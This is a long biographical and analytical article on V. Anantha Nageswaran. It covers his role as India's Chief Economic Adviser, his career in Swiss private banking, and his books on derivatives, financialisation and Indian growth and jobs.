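# V. Anantha Nageswaran: from finance economist to India's Chief Economic Adviser

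## What does India's Chief Economic Adviser do?

V. Anantha Nageswaran (born 1963) is an Indian economist who has been Chief Economic Adviser (CEA) to the Government of India, the senior economist in the Ministry of Finance, since 28 January 2022. He wrote a doctoral dissertation on exchange rates at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then worked in Swiss banks and investment management from the mid-1990s to about 2011, rising to global chief investment officer of Bank Julius Baer. For about the next ten years he taught, wrote and sat on company boards. He was also a part-time member of the prime minister's economic advisory council from 2019 to 2021, as Gulf News noted when he became CEA. The government has since extended his contract to 31 March 2027, according to The Week's *Govt extends tenure of CEA V Anantha Nageswaran till March 2027* (2025), and he was still in office at the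 end of October 2026, according to Business Standard's *CEA calls for economic resilience as India at 1991-like inflection point* (2026).

The CEA heads the Economic Division of the Department of Economic Affairs, the part of the finance ministry that also prepares the yearly Union Budget. According to Money9, the post is equivalent in rank to a Secretary to the Government of India, but the CEA does not run a department as Secretaries do. The Department of Economic Affairs has its own Secretary, and its official description of the CEA's division, *Economic Division*, calls the main functions "advisory in nature".

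A lot of this work is routine. The division's staff track prices, farm and factory output, bank credit and the public finances. They comment on policy notes that other ministries circulate, write briefs for ministers, deal with the credit rating agencies and organise the finance minister's meetings with industry, unions and economists before each budget. They also make the budget's growth projection, on which the government's estimates of tax revenue and of its deficit as a share of the economy both depend. One unit represents India in United Nations negotiations on climate finance.

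The CEA comes closest to executive power as the controlling authority of the Indian Economic Service, the branch of the civil service, founded in 1961, that supplies the government with economists. According to the service's *Cadre Control*, this role covers the rules and syllabus of the entrance examination, training, promotions, confidential reports, disciplinary cases, and the placing of officers in 45 ministries and departments. A separate unit, which has its own director but answers to the CEA, handles this work from day to day and may help decide where economists in other ministries are posted.

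The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which the prime minister heads, appoints the Chief Economic Adviser. Until 2009 the post came under the Union Public Service Commission, the constitutional body that recruits India's central civil servants, but the cabinet committee already had a say. According to Rediff's *Arvind Virmani to be new chief economic advisor* (2007), the committee approved Virmani, then an adviser at the Planning Commission, on an ad hoc deputation until he reached retirement age in June 2009. The 2009 change seems to have been in how a candidate comes before the committee.

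The ministry may now advertise the post. India TV's *Govt invites applications for chief economic adviser post* gave the terms of the October 2021 notice. Applicants needed a master's degree in economics or finance and six years' experience of economic research, advice or the evaluation of reforms, including a year of administration in the central government or a state government. They could come from universities, regulators, public banks or private financial institutions. The age limit was 56, but the selection committee kept the right to shortlist people who had not applied. Nageswaran was at least 57 by then, so presumably the committee shortlisted him without an application or the government waived the limit.

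### The Economic Survey

The Economic Survey, the finance ministry's yearly report on the Indian economy, is the only one of the CEA's duties that everyone agrees on. The first Survey covered 1950-51. According to Gulf News, the government has presented it separately from the budget, and before it, since 1964. It now usually comes out the day before. The units of the Economic Division draft the chapters in their own fields (the price unit covers inflation, and the external sector unit covers the balance of payments), and the CEA supervises the whole Survey. Its proposals don't bind the government, which may adopt them in the next day's budget, years later, or never.

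A CEA can therefore shape the document freely, and some have done so. Kaushik Basu, in office from 2009 to 2012, simplified the language and put graphics of economic theories on the cover. He also added a chapter on the small-scale foundations of large-scale policy, with trust and keeping contracts as a recurring theme. In *The importance of being Basu* (2012), the columnist A. K. Bhattacharya described these changes and doubted that they would last.

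It is unclear whether the Survey presents the government's views or the CEA's. The finance minister lays it before Parliament, yet it may include proposals that the cabinet has not considered or does not want. Bhattacharya, in *Different strokes in North Block* (North Block was the finance ministry's building in New Delhi), argued that it should present the government's views and not just the CEA's. Arun Jaitley, finance minister from 2014, accepted the ambiguity. Business Standard's *After an eventful tenure, CEA Arvind Subramanian bids farewell* recalled that he had to explain several times that a CEA's job was to come up with ideas, whether or not anyone carried them out. The drawback of Bhattacharya's proposal is that the Survey could then recommend only what the cabinet had already settled.

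The Survey does not strictly need a CEA. The post was vacant for thirteen months from September 2013 and again for about five months in 2018. Nageswaran took charge in January 2022, three days before the Survey for 2021-22 was due in Parliament. Sanjeev Sanyal, the ministry's Principal Economic Adviser, had supervised it.

### How much influence does the post carry?

Arvind Subramanian, CEA from October 2014 to July 2018, gave the best-known account of the office in his book *Of Counsel* (2018). *A Term in History*, an extract from the book, says the CEA has "no clear job description". The only required task is the Economic Survey, and the CEA can delegate even that. Nobody in government has to consult the CEA on any policy, so Subramanian argues that the CEA's usefulness depends on temperament, effort and relationships, and on whether important people choose to ask for advice. People usually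 summarise the book's view as being that the post carries no executive responsibility.

Gulf News took this for the grumbling of a disappointed man and replied that CEAs "have wielded enormous, if varied, clout". Its evidence is largely a list of former CEAs who rose to higher office. Manmohan Singh, CEA from 1972 to 1976, became prime minister in 2004. He, I. G. Patel, Bimal Jalan and Raghuram Rajan all went on to be governor of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The list shows that governments have appointed able economists as CEA and later given them bigger jobs, but not how much influence they had as CEA. Singh made the reforms for which he is famous as finance minister, with a minister's powers, from 1991, fifteen years after he left the CEA's office.

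The adviser's influence is easier to judge from particular pieces of advice. Arvind Subramanian pressed for more public investment in his first major document, the mid-year review of 2014-15, and the government followed with a record capital budget for 2015-16. Jaitley later gave him credit for it, though in a farewell tribute, where generous praise is expected. Business Standard also credited his 2016-17 Survey with the government's use of the bankruptcy code against bad loans. That Survey dwelt on the "twin balance sheet problem", meaning companies with too much debt and banks stuck with the loans. Parliament had already passed the code in May 2016, eight months before the Survey appeared, so the Survey can have influenced only how the government used the code.

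Cases in which the government ignored advice need the same care. NDTV (2019) carried the complaint that it had ignored good advice from Rajan on demonetisation, the overnight cancellation in November 2016 of over 86 percent of India's currency by value, and from Subramanian on a simple goods and services tax (GST). But Rajan gave his advice as governor of the Reserve Bank, more than two years after he had stopped being CEA, so his case is little evidence about the CEA's post. The GST case is relevant because Subramanian, as CEA, had proposed a simpler tax than the one India got. After leaving office, he still thought his version might have caused less trouble. Basu's best-known idea fared worse. He wanted to stop treating people as criminals for paying a bribe to get a service they were entitled to, so that they would dare to report the official. According to Bhattacharya, the anti-corruption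 movement of 2011 swept the proposal aside before anyone had properly discussed it.

In an interview, BloombergQuint's *Arvind Subramanian Predicts Universal Basic Income Will Figure In Poll Manifestos*, Subramanian said that an adviser who sees 20 or 30 of every 100 pieces of advice taken up is doing very well, and that one who expects 70 or 80 is fooling himself. He thought a CEA should have to earn a hearing. He earned his by building a team of 20 to 25 people and sending the finance minister and the prime minister advice on the economy every day. An official with such access can have considerable influence without the authority to order anything. That influence depends on who holds the office and who is finance minister, which is probably why people who have watched the office closely disagree so much about it.

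Access limits what a CEA can say in public. Business Standard's *Early exit*, an editorial on Subramanian's departure, described the job as both inside and outside the government, with the holder pushing for policies in private, arguing for reform in public and writing the Survey. In *Of Counsel* Subramanian asked for a CEA who is "fully supportive of the government without spinning on its behalf". That is hard to do. Basu spoke frankly in Washington in April 2012 about the political obstacles to reform, and had to issue a clarification within days. Subramanian's Survey discussed the short-term costs and long-term benefits of demonetisation, but he would not put a single figure on the damage. Anyone who reads a serving CEA's speeches for his real opinions has to allow for this, and Nageswaran's can be compared with his long public record from before he took office.

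### An unusual choice

For a long time, CEAs had usually worked in government before their appointment. Bhattacharya called Basu's appointment in 2009 "unusual" because Basu had never worked for any government, and treated it as an experiment. Such appointments later became the usual practice. In *How the government should recruit its economists*, the columnist T. C. A. Srinivasa Raghavan (2019) complained of "parachuting", in which economists came from abroad or from a campus, stayed a few years, and returned to their universities with a better CV, leaving little behind. He wanted applicants to have at least ten years of government service.

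The four CEAs before Nageswaran had all made their names in research:

- Kaushik Basu (2009-12), an economic theorist, came from Cornell University and had earlier taught at the Delhi School of Economics.
- Raghuram Rajan (2012-13) trained as an engineer before he turned to finance. He was a professor at the University of Chicago and had been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
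- Arvind Subramanian (2014-18), a trade economist with an Oxford doctorate, had worked in the IMF's research department and came from a Washington think tank.
- Krishnamurthy Subramanian (2018-21), no relation, was an associate professor at the Indian School of Business in Hyderabad, as The Tribune reported on his appointment. His Chicago doctorate was in financial economics.

Finance was already a familiar subject in the office. Two of these four, Rajan and Krishnamurthy Subramanian, were finance scholars who built their reputations on research that other academics read and checked. Krishnamurthy Subramanian had also spent some time working with JPMorgan Chase and the Indian bank ICICI. Nageswaran, however, had practised finance for most of his working life. He spent seventeen years in banking and investment management, much of it in private banking, which manages wealthy people's money.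 There, clients read his views and judged them by how their investments did.

The contrast can be overstated, because by 2022 Nageswaran had been out of banking for about a decade and had been dean of a business school. The government was hiring a teacher and columnist as much as a banker. He fails Srinivasa Raghavan's test of ten years in government, but so do his four immediate predecessors, and unlike Basu, he had at least advised a government closely.

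He had done so on the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM), which advises the prime minister directly, either on questions he refers to it or on ones it chooses itself. According to the EAC-PM's *About Us*, it now has a chairman, three full-time members and eleven part-time ones. Prime ministers have dissolved and re-formed the council several times, while the CEA holds a standing post in the finance ministry, directs a division of civil servants and has to produce a Survey every year. The council's part-time members can keep their outside jobs, and they have included economists and fund managers from J.P. Morgan, Credit Suisse and Kotak Mahindra. People from the financial markets had therefore already served on the council when the government put one in charge of the Economic Division.

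## How did he become a private bank's chief investment officer?

Nageswaran is from Madurai, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. According to Inmathi, a news site in the state, he studied for his first degree, in commerce, at the city's American College. He finished it in 1983 and earned a postgraduate diploma in management in 1985 from the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad, one of India's leading business schools. The institute could not award degrees at the time, so some biographies list the diploma and others an MBA.

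Nageswaran received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1994. It was in finance, not economics, according to Carnegie Endowment's *V. Anantha Nageswaran*, which describes the dissertation as work on "the empirical behavior of exchange rates". A newspaper report, *V Anantha Nageswaran named new Chief Economic Advisor* (2022), wrongly says the degree was from MIT, probably because both universities have "Massachusetts" in their names. *Venkatraman Anantha-Nageswaran*, from Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank where he was once a fellow, wrongly dates the degree to 1984, a year before he left IIM Ahmedabad.

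His biographies don't give the title, data or findings of his dissertation. They also skip from 1985 to 1994. An American doctorate usually takes four to six years, so he probably worked somewhere for three to five years before starting his.

### Forecasting exchange rates

Research on the problem he had chosen was in a poor state. Frankel and Rose's *Empirical Research on Nominal Exchange Rates* (1995) surveyed the field as it stood when he finished. They had circulated the text in September 1994 as *A Survey of Empirical Research on Nominal Exchange Rates*. Most large industrial countries had let their currencies float in early 1973, so economists could finally test their theories of what moves a floating rate.

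The standard theory was the monetary model. An exchange rate is the price of one country's money in another's, so the supply of each money and the demand for it ought to determine the rate. People want to hold more money when their incomes are higher, and less when interest rates are higher. If goods also cost about the same on both sides of a border, the exchange rate follows from the two countries' price levels. Leaving out random disturbances, the model comes down to one line:

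s = (m − m*) − β(y − y*) + α(i − i*)

Here s is the price of foreign currency, m is the money supply and y is real income, all in logarithms. The interest rate is i, and an asterisk marks the foreign country. Economists estimate the positive numbers α and β from past data.

Take an invented currency that trades at 100 to the dollar. Over a year its country's money supply grows 5 percent more than America's and its income 2 percent more, while the gap in interest rates stays the same. With β equal to 1, the model predicts that the dollar will cost about 3 percent more, or 103. The rival forecast is the random walk, on which each change is unpredictable and the best guess for next year's rate is this year's rate, 100. Four invented years might go like this:

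| Year | Rate at start (random-walk forecast) | Model's forecast | Actual rate at end | Random walk's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 103 | 98 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 101 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 101 | 104 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 102 | 103 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 2.25 | 3 |

The model comes closer in two of the four years and gets the direction right in both. It is still less accurate on average because its errors are larger when it is wrong.

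Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff ran this kind of contest on exchange-rate data in 1983, with several models. They gave the models the actual later values of money, income and the other inputs, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, no model reliably beat the random walk at short and medium horizons.

Economists had other models. In Rudiger Dornbusch's, the prices of goods adjust slowly, so a change in the money supply at first pushes the exchange rate past its eventual level. In another, investors don't treat domestic and foreign bonds as interchangeable, so the supply of each country's bonds also affects the exchange rate. The Dornbusch model did well at first, especially on the mark and the dollar, then failed the same forecasting test. A few later studies reported better results, but Frankel and Rose judged that nobody had overturned the 1983 finding in an entirely convincing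 way.

Frankel and Rose also compared floating exchange rates with fixed ones. When governments held the yen steady against the dollar before 1973 and the pound steady against the mark in 1990-92, money and output did not become correspondingly steadier. This is evidence against the view that money and output cause most of the day-to-day movement in a floating rate.

Theory explains exchange rates better over long periods. Frankel and Rose accepted an older observation that the currency of a country with high inflation tends to fall by about the difference in inflation rates. If Indian prices rise 6 percent a year and American prices 2 percent, the rupee should lose about 4 percent a year against the dollar over a long period, though it may well rise in any one year. As CEA, Nageswaran gave the same account in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, saying that a currency's value "ultimately"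 depends on a country's inflation compared with the other country's. He added that the rupee was not reflecting the strength of the Indian economy and that he thought this would be temporary. How far the 1983 result counts against that forecast depends on how long "temporary" is.

Whether his own dissertation tested Meese and Rogoff's result, or agreed with it, isn't clear from the descriptions of it.

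### Union Bank of Switzerland and Credit Suisse

In 1994 he went straight from this subject into a job that required exchange-rate forecasts, as a currency economist at the Union Bank of Switzerland, now part of UBS. Currency economists tell traders, company treasurers and investors why exchange rates have moved and where they expect them to go. Clients want a forecast even if the evidence for it is weak. The job is also useful in ways that don't require forecasting better than a random walk, such as estimating how much a client could lose on an unprotected currency position.

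He then worked for Credit Suisse in Switzerland and Singapore until 2004. Development Asia's *V Anantha Nageswaran*, an official biography, gives his position as Head of Research and Investment Consulting at Credit Suisse Private Banking in Asia. The job involved forming a view of markets and turning it into advice for individual clients, who differed in how much risk they would take and when they needed their money.

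Moving from currencies to whole portfolios is a smaller step than it looks, because foreign investments are also bets on currencies. A client in Singapore, for example, may own American bonds, Swiss shares and a deposit in pounds. A foreign bond that pays 4 percent loses money for its owner if its currency falls by 8 percent.

His best-documented success at Credit Suisse was in an investment game run by the magazine FinanceAsia. On 15 October 2002, the magazine gave each of four private banks an imaginary $5 million to invest for a client who would accept moderate risk and wanted a return of at least 5 percent a year. The banks could change their portfolios once a quarter. Credit Suisse led after the first quarter before another bank overtook it, according to FinanceAsia's *Our model portfolio game*. It finished first with a return of 34 percent, according to FinanceAsia's *Credit Suisse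 Private Banking is the winner*. Nageswaran made the decisions on global asset allocation, meaning how much to hold in shares, bonds, currencies and other assets.

The magazine later put the win in 2003, but FinanceAsia dates its own report of the result to 26 July 2004, and the game was planned to last two years, so the later date is surely right. A gain of 34 percent over about 21 months is about 18 percent a year, more than three times the client's target. The timing helped, because American share prices had reached the bottom of a long fall six days before the game began.

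Nageswaran said that winning "really vindicated our approach", but the win is weak evidence of that. Four equally skilful banks would each have had a one in four chance of coming first, and a single game can't distinguish good judgement from a portfolio that happened to suit a recovery.

### The Libran fund

The win gave him something to show investors. FinanceAsia's *Ex-Credit Suisse private bankers launch hedge fund* announced that he and two former colleagues would start the Libran Global Macro Fund in Singapore in the fourth quarter of what must have been 2004 or 2005. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment pool, usually for wealthy people and institutions. A global macro fund bets on large economic movements, such as a fall in a currency or a rise in interest rates, and can profit from falling prices as well as rising ones. This suited his experience of studying exchange rates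 and allocating money across the world's markets.

FinanceAsia reported that the partners expected to begin with only $5 million to $15 million from friends, family and acquaintances. Hedge funds at the time commonly charged 2 percent of assets a year plus a share of profits. On those terms, Libran would have had $100,000 to $300,000 a year to pay three partners and run an office until it made profits or attracted more investment.

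There seems to be no published account of the fund's opening, or of any returns. If it opened, Nageswaran did not stay long, because he was working for another bank by July 2006.

Official biographies leave out Libran, his only known attempt to run a hedge fund. Those from Development Asia and the World Bank, and *Dr V Anantha Nageswaran*, from the Vivekananda International Foundation, a Delhi think tank, name only the three banks. Two of the three describe a seventeen-year corporate career from 1994 to 2011, but that count includes a break. The Org's *Venkatraman Anantha Nageswaran* has him at Union Bank of Switzerland and Credit Suisse from 1994 to 2004, and at Julius Baer from July 2006. So he spent about fifteen years in banks, with a gap of up to two and a half years, when he was involved with Libran. The biographies may leave it out only because the fund came to nothing, though the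 Development Asia one does mention the Aavishkaar venture capital fund, which he helped to found in 2001.

### Julius Baer

Bank Julius Baer, a private bank based in Zurich, hired him in July 2006 as head of research for Asia, based in Singapore. He began his column in *Mint* the following year. In March 2009 the bank made him chief investment officer (CIO). A private bank's CIO sets the bank's view of each market but doesn't usually pick investments for each client. If the CIO wants clients to hold more shares, the bank may recommend moving, say, 5 percent of a balanced portfolio from bonds to shares, and its advisers then pass this on to hundreds or thousands of clients.

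Sources differ on whether his job covered the whole bank or only Asia-Pacific. The official biographies call him "Global Chief Investment Officer". Lee (2009), in *Go 'soft', go Asian, go for gold*, a report for Singapore's Business Times, calls him "chief investment officer at Julius Baer, Asia-Pacific", but the report came out on 21 February 2009, before the March appointment. According to The Org, he became CIO "for the bank" in March. GlobalCapital's *Julius Baer CIO pinpoints three key topics*, on his advice for 2010, also gives his title without a region. He most likely held a regional post first and then the one for the whole bank, so "global" is probably correct, although the word comes from biographies that largely repeat one another.

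The biographies don't explain why Julius Baer promoted him. By then he had worked for private banks in Asia for years, and he was willing to take clear positions in public when many investors were frightened.

The Business Times event of February 2009 is the best example. Stock markets were still falling after the financial crisis, and Nageswaran spoke alongside Marc Faber, a fund manager known as Dr Doom for his gloomy forecasts. According to Lee, Nageswaran recommended starting to buy shares in Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan. Everyone expected dreadful export figures there, and analysts had already cut their profit forecasts, so he thought share prices already reflected the bad news. He was more wary of China, India and Indonesia, where investors still hoped that large home markets would protect them.

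He also said gold could at least double within 12 to 24 months, and recommended soft commodities (crops such as sugar, coffee and cotton) as a hedge against inflation and climate change. He said holders of the British pound should sell when it rose, because Britain's financial assets were eight times its yearly output, compared with four times in the United States.

Later market prices give a mixed verdict:

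- Shares in his four export markets rose by roughly half or more within a year. Indian shares rose by about 80 percent and Indonesian shares nearly doubled, so his preference for the smaller markets was right mainly against mainland China.
- Gold was near $1,000 an ounce when he spoke and about $1,400 two years later. It approached $1,900 in September 2011, which was after his deadline and still short of double.
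- Sugar, coffee and cotton all more than doubled in two years.
- The pound rose from about $1.44 to about $1.54 in a year. Against the Singapore dollar, the currency of many people in his audience, it hardly moved, so a random walk would have done well.

GlobalCapital reported that his themes for 2010 were rising Asian currencies, agricultural commodities and Thai shares. All three did well, and the Thai market ended the year about 40 percent higher.

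This good run proves little about his skill. Nearly every risky asset recovered after March 2009, so most of his successful calls rested on one judgment, that the panic had gone too far. He deserves credit for making it in February. But these are only the forecasts that journalists reported, and he must have given clients many more. A strategist who is right 55 percent of the time would need about 400 independent forecasts before the record was clearly better than chance. At one forecast a week, that would take almost eight years, longer than he spent at Julius Baer.

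He left the bank in 2011, after a little over two years as CIO. The biographies give no reason. From July of that year he worked for himself as a writer, consultant and teacher.

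## What did he argue as a teacher, author and columnist?

After leaving Julius Baer, Nageswaran taught part-time at Singapore Management University and at the Wealth Management Institute, which trains private bankers in Singapore. By late 2016 he was also teaching at the Indian Institutes of Management in Bangalore and Indore. According to Inmathi, he was dean of the IFMR Graduate School of Business in Chennai and a visiting professor of economics at Krea University before he joined the prime minister's advisory council in 2019.

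He helped found the Aavishkaar fund, which invests in businesses with a social purpose, and the Takshashila Institution, a centre for research and teaching in public policy. When the government made him CEA, he was a director of several companies, including TVS Logistics and Aparajitha Corporate Services.

Nageswaran wrote his main works of these years with two members of the Indian Administrative Service, the elite branch of the bureaucracy. T. V. Somanathan was a director at the World Bank when he and Nageswaran published their first book in 2015. He then worked in the Prime Minister's Office until 2017 and became Finance Secretary in April 2021, before Nageswaran joined the finance ministry. Gulzar Natarajan joined the service in 1999. When he and Nageswaran published *Can India Grow?* (2016), he had just left a post as director in the Prime Minister's Office and was working in London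 for the Global Innovation Fund. Outsiders can't tell who wrote which pages, but Natarajan presumably contributed much to the passages on how files move through Indian ministries.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil, an interest rate or whether a company defaults. A wheat farmer can use one to fix the price of next summer's crop, and a speculator can use the same contract to bet on that price. In *The Economics of Derivatives*, Somanathan and Nageswaran wrote that both had wondered since their doctoral research whether derivatives markets help or harm the economy, and that both had at some time traded in them.

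Somanathan and Nageswaran compared derivatives to nuclear energy, a source of great power and possible destruction. The face value of the contracts outstanding in 2012 was $687 trillion, over nine times the world's yearly output. Face value exaggerates the amounts at stake, because many contracts cancel out and far smaller sums change hands. But they calculated that even a twentieth of it equalled about half of world output, up from about 4 percent in 1995.

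Their firmest proposal is to tighten the rules on credit default swaps. Suppose a bank has lent a company $100 million and pays a seller $2 million a year to cover the loss if the company defaults. A hedge fund that has lent the company nothing can buy the same contract and profit from a default, like someone who insures a neighbour's house and hopes for a fire. Somanathan (2015), in *Regulatory Policy for Derivatives*, the book's last chapter, would let only those who stand to lose money from a default buy this protection, and would make sellers hold reserves against it. He also wanted central clearing for all derivatives that investors resell, so that a clearing house guarantees both sides of each trade. Restricting who can buy swaps would reduce trading, which would make swap prices a less informative early warning of trouble at a borrower.

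Business Standard's friendly review, *Derivative dangers in financial markets*, complained that the authors had "hedged" on whether the costs of derivatives exceed the benefits. The reviewer, who had written opinion pieces with each of them, also wanted a plain answer on India, where speculative derivatives trading was nearly 20 times the size of ordinary share trading. The complaint about India is harder to answer than the first, which is a little unfair because the authors had set out to explain when derivatives help and when they harm, and a single verdict on all derivatives would be of little use to a regulator.

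### The Rise of Finance

Four years later Nageswaran was much less even-handed. In *The Rise of Finance*, published in May 2019, he and Natarajan attacked "financialisation", the growing influence of financial markets, firms and motives over the rest of the economy, though only in excess. They followed Y. V. Reddy, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, in defining excess as the undue influence of finance on commodity markets, company accounts and household budgets.

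Their history starts in the 1970s. American consumer prices rose by almost half between 1975 and 1980, while growth was slow and competition from Japan and Europe was increasing. Washington began to deregulate banks and markets, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, set out to bring down inflation. Wages are the largest cost for most firms, so in practice, they argue, fighting inflation meant holding down wages. Nobody limited credit in a similar way. Banks lent freely, and the borrowed money pushed up the prices of assets such as shares and houses. The pattern then spread abroad because the dollar was the world's main currency. America ran large trade deficits, and countries with surpluses sent much of the money back to Wall Street.

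Nageswaran and Natarajan compare this with the founding of the Bank of England in the 1690s, when creditors financed the government's wars and received a monopoly on banknotes in return. They argue that the financial sector paid for Ronald Reagan's deficits in the 1980s and got deregulation in return. The case for such a bargain under Reagan rests mostly on its resemblance to the English one, which was set out in a written charter.

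They also explain why ordinary arguments for free markets fail in finance. People buy less rice when its price rises, but they often buy more shares when share prices rise, because they expect further gains. When share prices fall, more people sell. Trouble at one bank spreads to others because outsiders can't see which banks are sound. Competition makes things worse, since banks win business by charging less and checking borrowers less carefully.

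Nageswaran and Natarajan's (2019) central claim, in *Conclusion*, is that financialisation shaped how central banks set policy, and that this policy then fed financialisation. If a central bank cuts interest rates whenever share prices collapse but does not raise them when share prices soar, investors learn that it is fairly safe to borrow and buy shares. They borrow more, so the next collapse threatens more of the economy and the central bank has a stronger reason to step in. Nageswaran and Natarajan thought the Federal Reserve's bond purchases after 2008 took this to its extreme. According to the Independent Institute, Raghuram Rajan, the former CEA, similarly argued in a later book that such policies kept interest rates too low for too long.

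There is good evidence that finance grew. The economist Alan Taylor, whom they quote, found that loans stayed at around half of yearly output for a century and then doubled after the 1970s. Banks' total assets tripled, while the amount of money in the economy hardly changed relative to output.

The evidence that this growth caused the damage is weaker. They report that American financial firms' share of profits doubled between 1948-74 and 1975-2014, while productivity growth halved. Comparing two periods can't separate the effect of finance from everything else that changed in the 1970s, and they acknowledge that the easy growth of post-war reconstruction had run out by then.

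They also use a study of 17 rich countries between 1997 and 2007, by Ewa Karwowski and two colleagues. It found that deregulation went together with more household debt and a larger financial sector, but not with more financial activity by ordinary companies. They admit they would have expected otherwise. They add that the study rules out foreign investment as a factor. This is odd, because the strongest correlation in the table they reprint (0.83, where 1 is a perfect match) links foreign inflows to the debts of the financial sector, which would have helped their argument about money from abroad.

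WIMWIAN's *The Rise of Finance*, an abstract of the book on an IIM Ahmedabad site, lists the cures:

- The Federal Reserve should stop giving asset prices a central place in its decisions.
- The world should stop depending on a single currency.
- Banks should follow simple rules on capital, the money that shareholders stand to lose.
- Countries should feel free to manage flows of foreign money.
- Governments should discourage debt and break up concentrations of market power.

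The capital rule is meant to help banks survive larger losses. If a bank's $100 of assets lose 5 percent of their value, it fails with $4 of capital but survives with $15. Critics usually object that banks would charge more for loans, or that lending would move to firms outside the rules. The authors also wanted central banks to aim for higher inflation, 4 percent in the West and 6 percent in developing countries, to leave more room for wages to rise. India's target at the time was 4 percent, with an upper limit of 6 percent.

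They say that only America can lead these changes, but America gains from the dollar's position, and its financial firms gain from the present rules. The book's *Foreword* (2019) also says that the 2008 crisis may have come from markets capturing regulators and governments. If so, giving regulators more discretion would not help much, which is a reason to prefer simple capital rules that leave less to lobby over.

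Reviewers in Business Standard were respectful but unpersuaded. In *Managing the Hydra*, Raghavan called the book "virtually bereft of economics", although one of its authors was a good friend of his. He recommended a return to Keynes and to the identity Y = C + I + G + X − M, under which national output equals consumption, investment, government spending and exports, less imports. But that identity is true by definition, whatever the size of the financial sector, so it can't explain why finance grew. The book does contain economics, expressed in words. Its authors distrusted mathematical models, which they thought had lent false precision to arguments for leaving markets alone. Raghavan still has a point, because without some model, mathematical or not, it is hard to say how much of the harm came from each of deregulation, the dollar and low interest rates.

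Praveen Chakravarty, a political economist, objected in *Financialisation and its discontents* that they had treated a social problem as a merely economic one. He worried about talented people who move money around when they could be working on health or education, and about financiers who buy political influence. He doubted that the book would add much to the debate. His complaint is really about emphasis, because the book does say that finance changed what students chose to study, and it calls the capture of political institutions more corrosive than inequality itself.

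As a chief investment officer in 2009, Nageswaran told wealthy clients what to buy, and the recovery that made his advice look good was partly due to the Federal Reserve policies he later condemned. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and his experience meant he knew how investors interpret a central bank's promises.

For India, the book recommends nearly the opposite of what it recommends for America: deeper financial markets, wider access to banks, and less "financial repression", meaning rules that push savings towards the government at low interest rates. Chakravarty noticed that the authors also saw benefits in the nationalisation of India's large banks in 1969. In 2016 they had written that it was hard to call nationalisation a success, because so many Indians still had no bank account. By mid-2022 Nageswaran was writing that it had helped to bring people into the banking system for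 its first three decades. He seems to have changed his mind, or at least his emphasis.

### Why growth would disappoint

In *Can India Grow?* the two had argued that India should stop expecting growth of 8 percent or more a year. The boom of 2003-08 had depended on cheap foreign capital and fast-growing world trade, and every earlier spurt had ended in some mix of trade deficits, bad loans and inflation. They advised the government to promise less and deliver more. They quoted the economist Dani Rodrik, who thought India could sustain 4 or 5 percent. Growth in the four years before the pandemic averaged a little over 6 percent in official figures, above Rodrik's range but below the 8 percent they had warned against expecting.

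The most original part is about state capability, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Nageswaran and Natarajan argued that a weak state worsens all the shortages of capital, skills and infrastructure that most accounts of slow growth list, because officials have to carry out every remedy.

Their best example is the district, the level at which most Indians meet the government. A civil servant called the collector runs each one. The structure and staffing of district offices had hardly changed since independence in 1947, even though governments had given them welfare schemes to deliver, development projects to run, markets to regulate and contracts with private firms to manage. State governments hired consultants to fill the gap, which the authors dismissed as a palliative.

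India also needed about 40,000 town planners but had 3,000 registered ones. Hyderabad had four food inspectors, while New York City had 180 for its 24,000 restaurants. India had about 1,600 public employees for every 100,000 people, compared with about 7,700 in the United States.

But a richer country can afford more officials, so the American figure is not a realistic target. The authors also complained of teachers, doctors and nurses who don't turn up for work, a problem that hiring more people does not solve. They knew this, and listed corruption, weak supervision and political interference as further causes. It is unclear how much new staff would achieve unless those problems were also addressed.

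They traced a second weakness to fear among officials. An official could be prosecuted for a decision that benefited a private company, even without proof that he had meant to do wrong. Auditors could also estimate years later what the state might have earned from a different choice. In the most famous case, over mobile phone licences, they put the loss at 1.76 trillion rupees. Officials therefore delayed decisions, appealed every court case, or held auctions even where auctions worked badly. Nageswaran and Natarajan wanted to keep the checks but have investigators separate honest mistakes from corruption. In 2018, Parliament removed the clause that allowed such prosecutions from the anti-corruption law.

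The third weakness they saw was the finance ministry, which Nageswaran would join five years later. They thought it went well beyond controlling the budget and rewrote other ministries' schemes without understanding them. When the government began paying benefits straight into bank accounts, independent studies found that banks would need a commission of 2.63 percent to break even on rural payments. The ministry allowed 1 percent, with a ceiling of 10 rupees. On a payment of 2,000 rupees, a bank would spend about 53 rupees and get back 10.

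The report makes mistakes, such as saying that India had not reached the World Bank's lower-middle-income group, which it had joined almost a decade earlier. Speakers at the report's launch blamed colonial rule for a state that still thinks of itself as "the boss", according to Carnegie India's *India's Long-term Growth Prospects* (2017).

### Jobs

Nageswaran repeated that complaint about the state's attitude in *India's Quest for Jobs*, which he and Natarajan published in September 2019. Between 10 and 12 million young Indians were entering the workforce each year, according to an extract in ThePrint's *In India's quest for jobs*. Policy had long favoured very small businesses, with tax breaks and lighter rules that a firm lost when it grew. In a summary on his blog, *A job creation policy agenda for India* (2019), Natarajan says the government should shift its attention from large firms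 and micro-enterprises to young, formal, growing firms with educated founders. These create most new jobs, especially in their first five years or so. One proposal was to help small firms with management.

The two authors also criticised an "anti-big bias" in Indian policy, which is consistent with their choice of small firms if the aim is for small firms to become big. A burdensome rule that applies only to workshops with ten or more employees gives an owner with nine a reason not to hire another.

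Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow had shown in 2014 that Indian firms rarely grow much. A 40-year-old American factory employs more than seven times as many people as a new one, while a surviving Indian factory roughly doubles in size by the same age. That supports the diagnosis but also shows how hard the remedy is, because officials can't easily tell which young firms will grow, and many close and take their jobs with them.

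### The columns

Nageswaran wrote a weekly column in *Mint* from 2007 until he took office in early 2022, which would come to more than 700 columns. He also kept two blogs. *Musings on the fifth anniversary of GST and more* describes one as covering finance, economics and politics, with occasional posts on cricket and tennis, and the other as spiritual and reflective. He stayed off social media because he didn't want to have to comment on things immediately.

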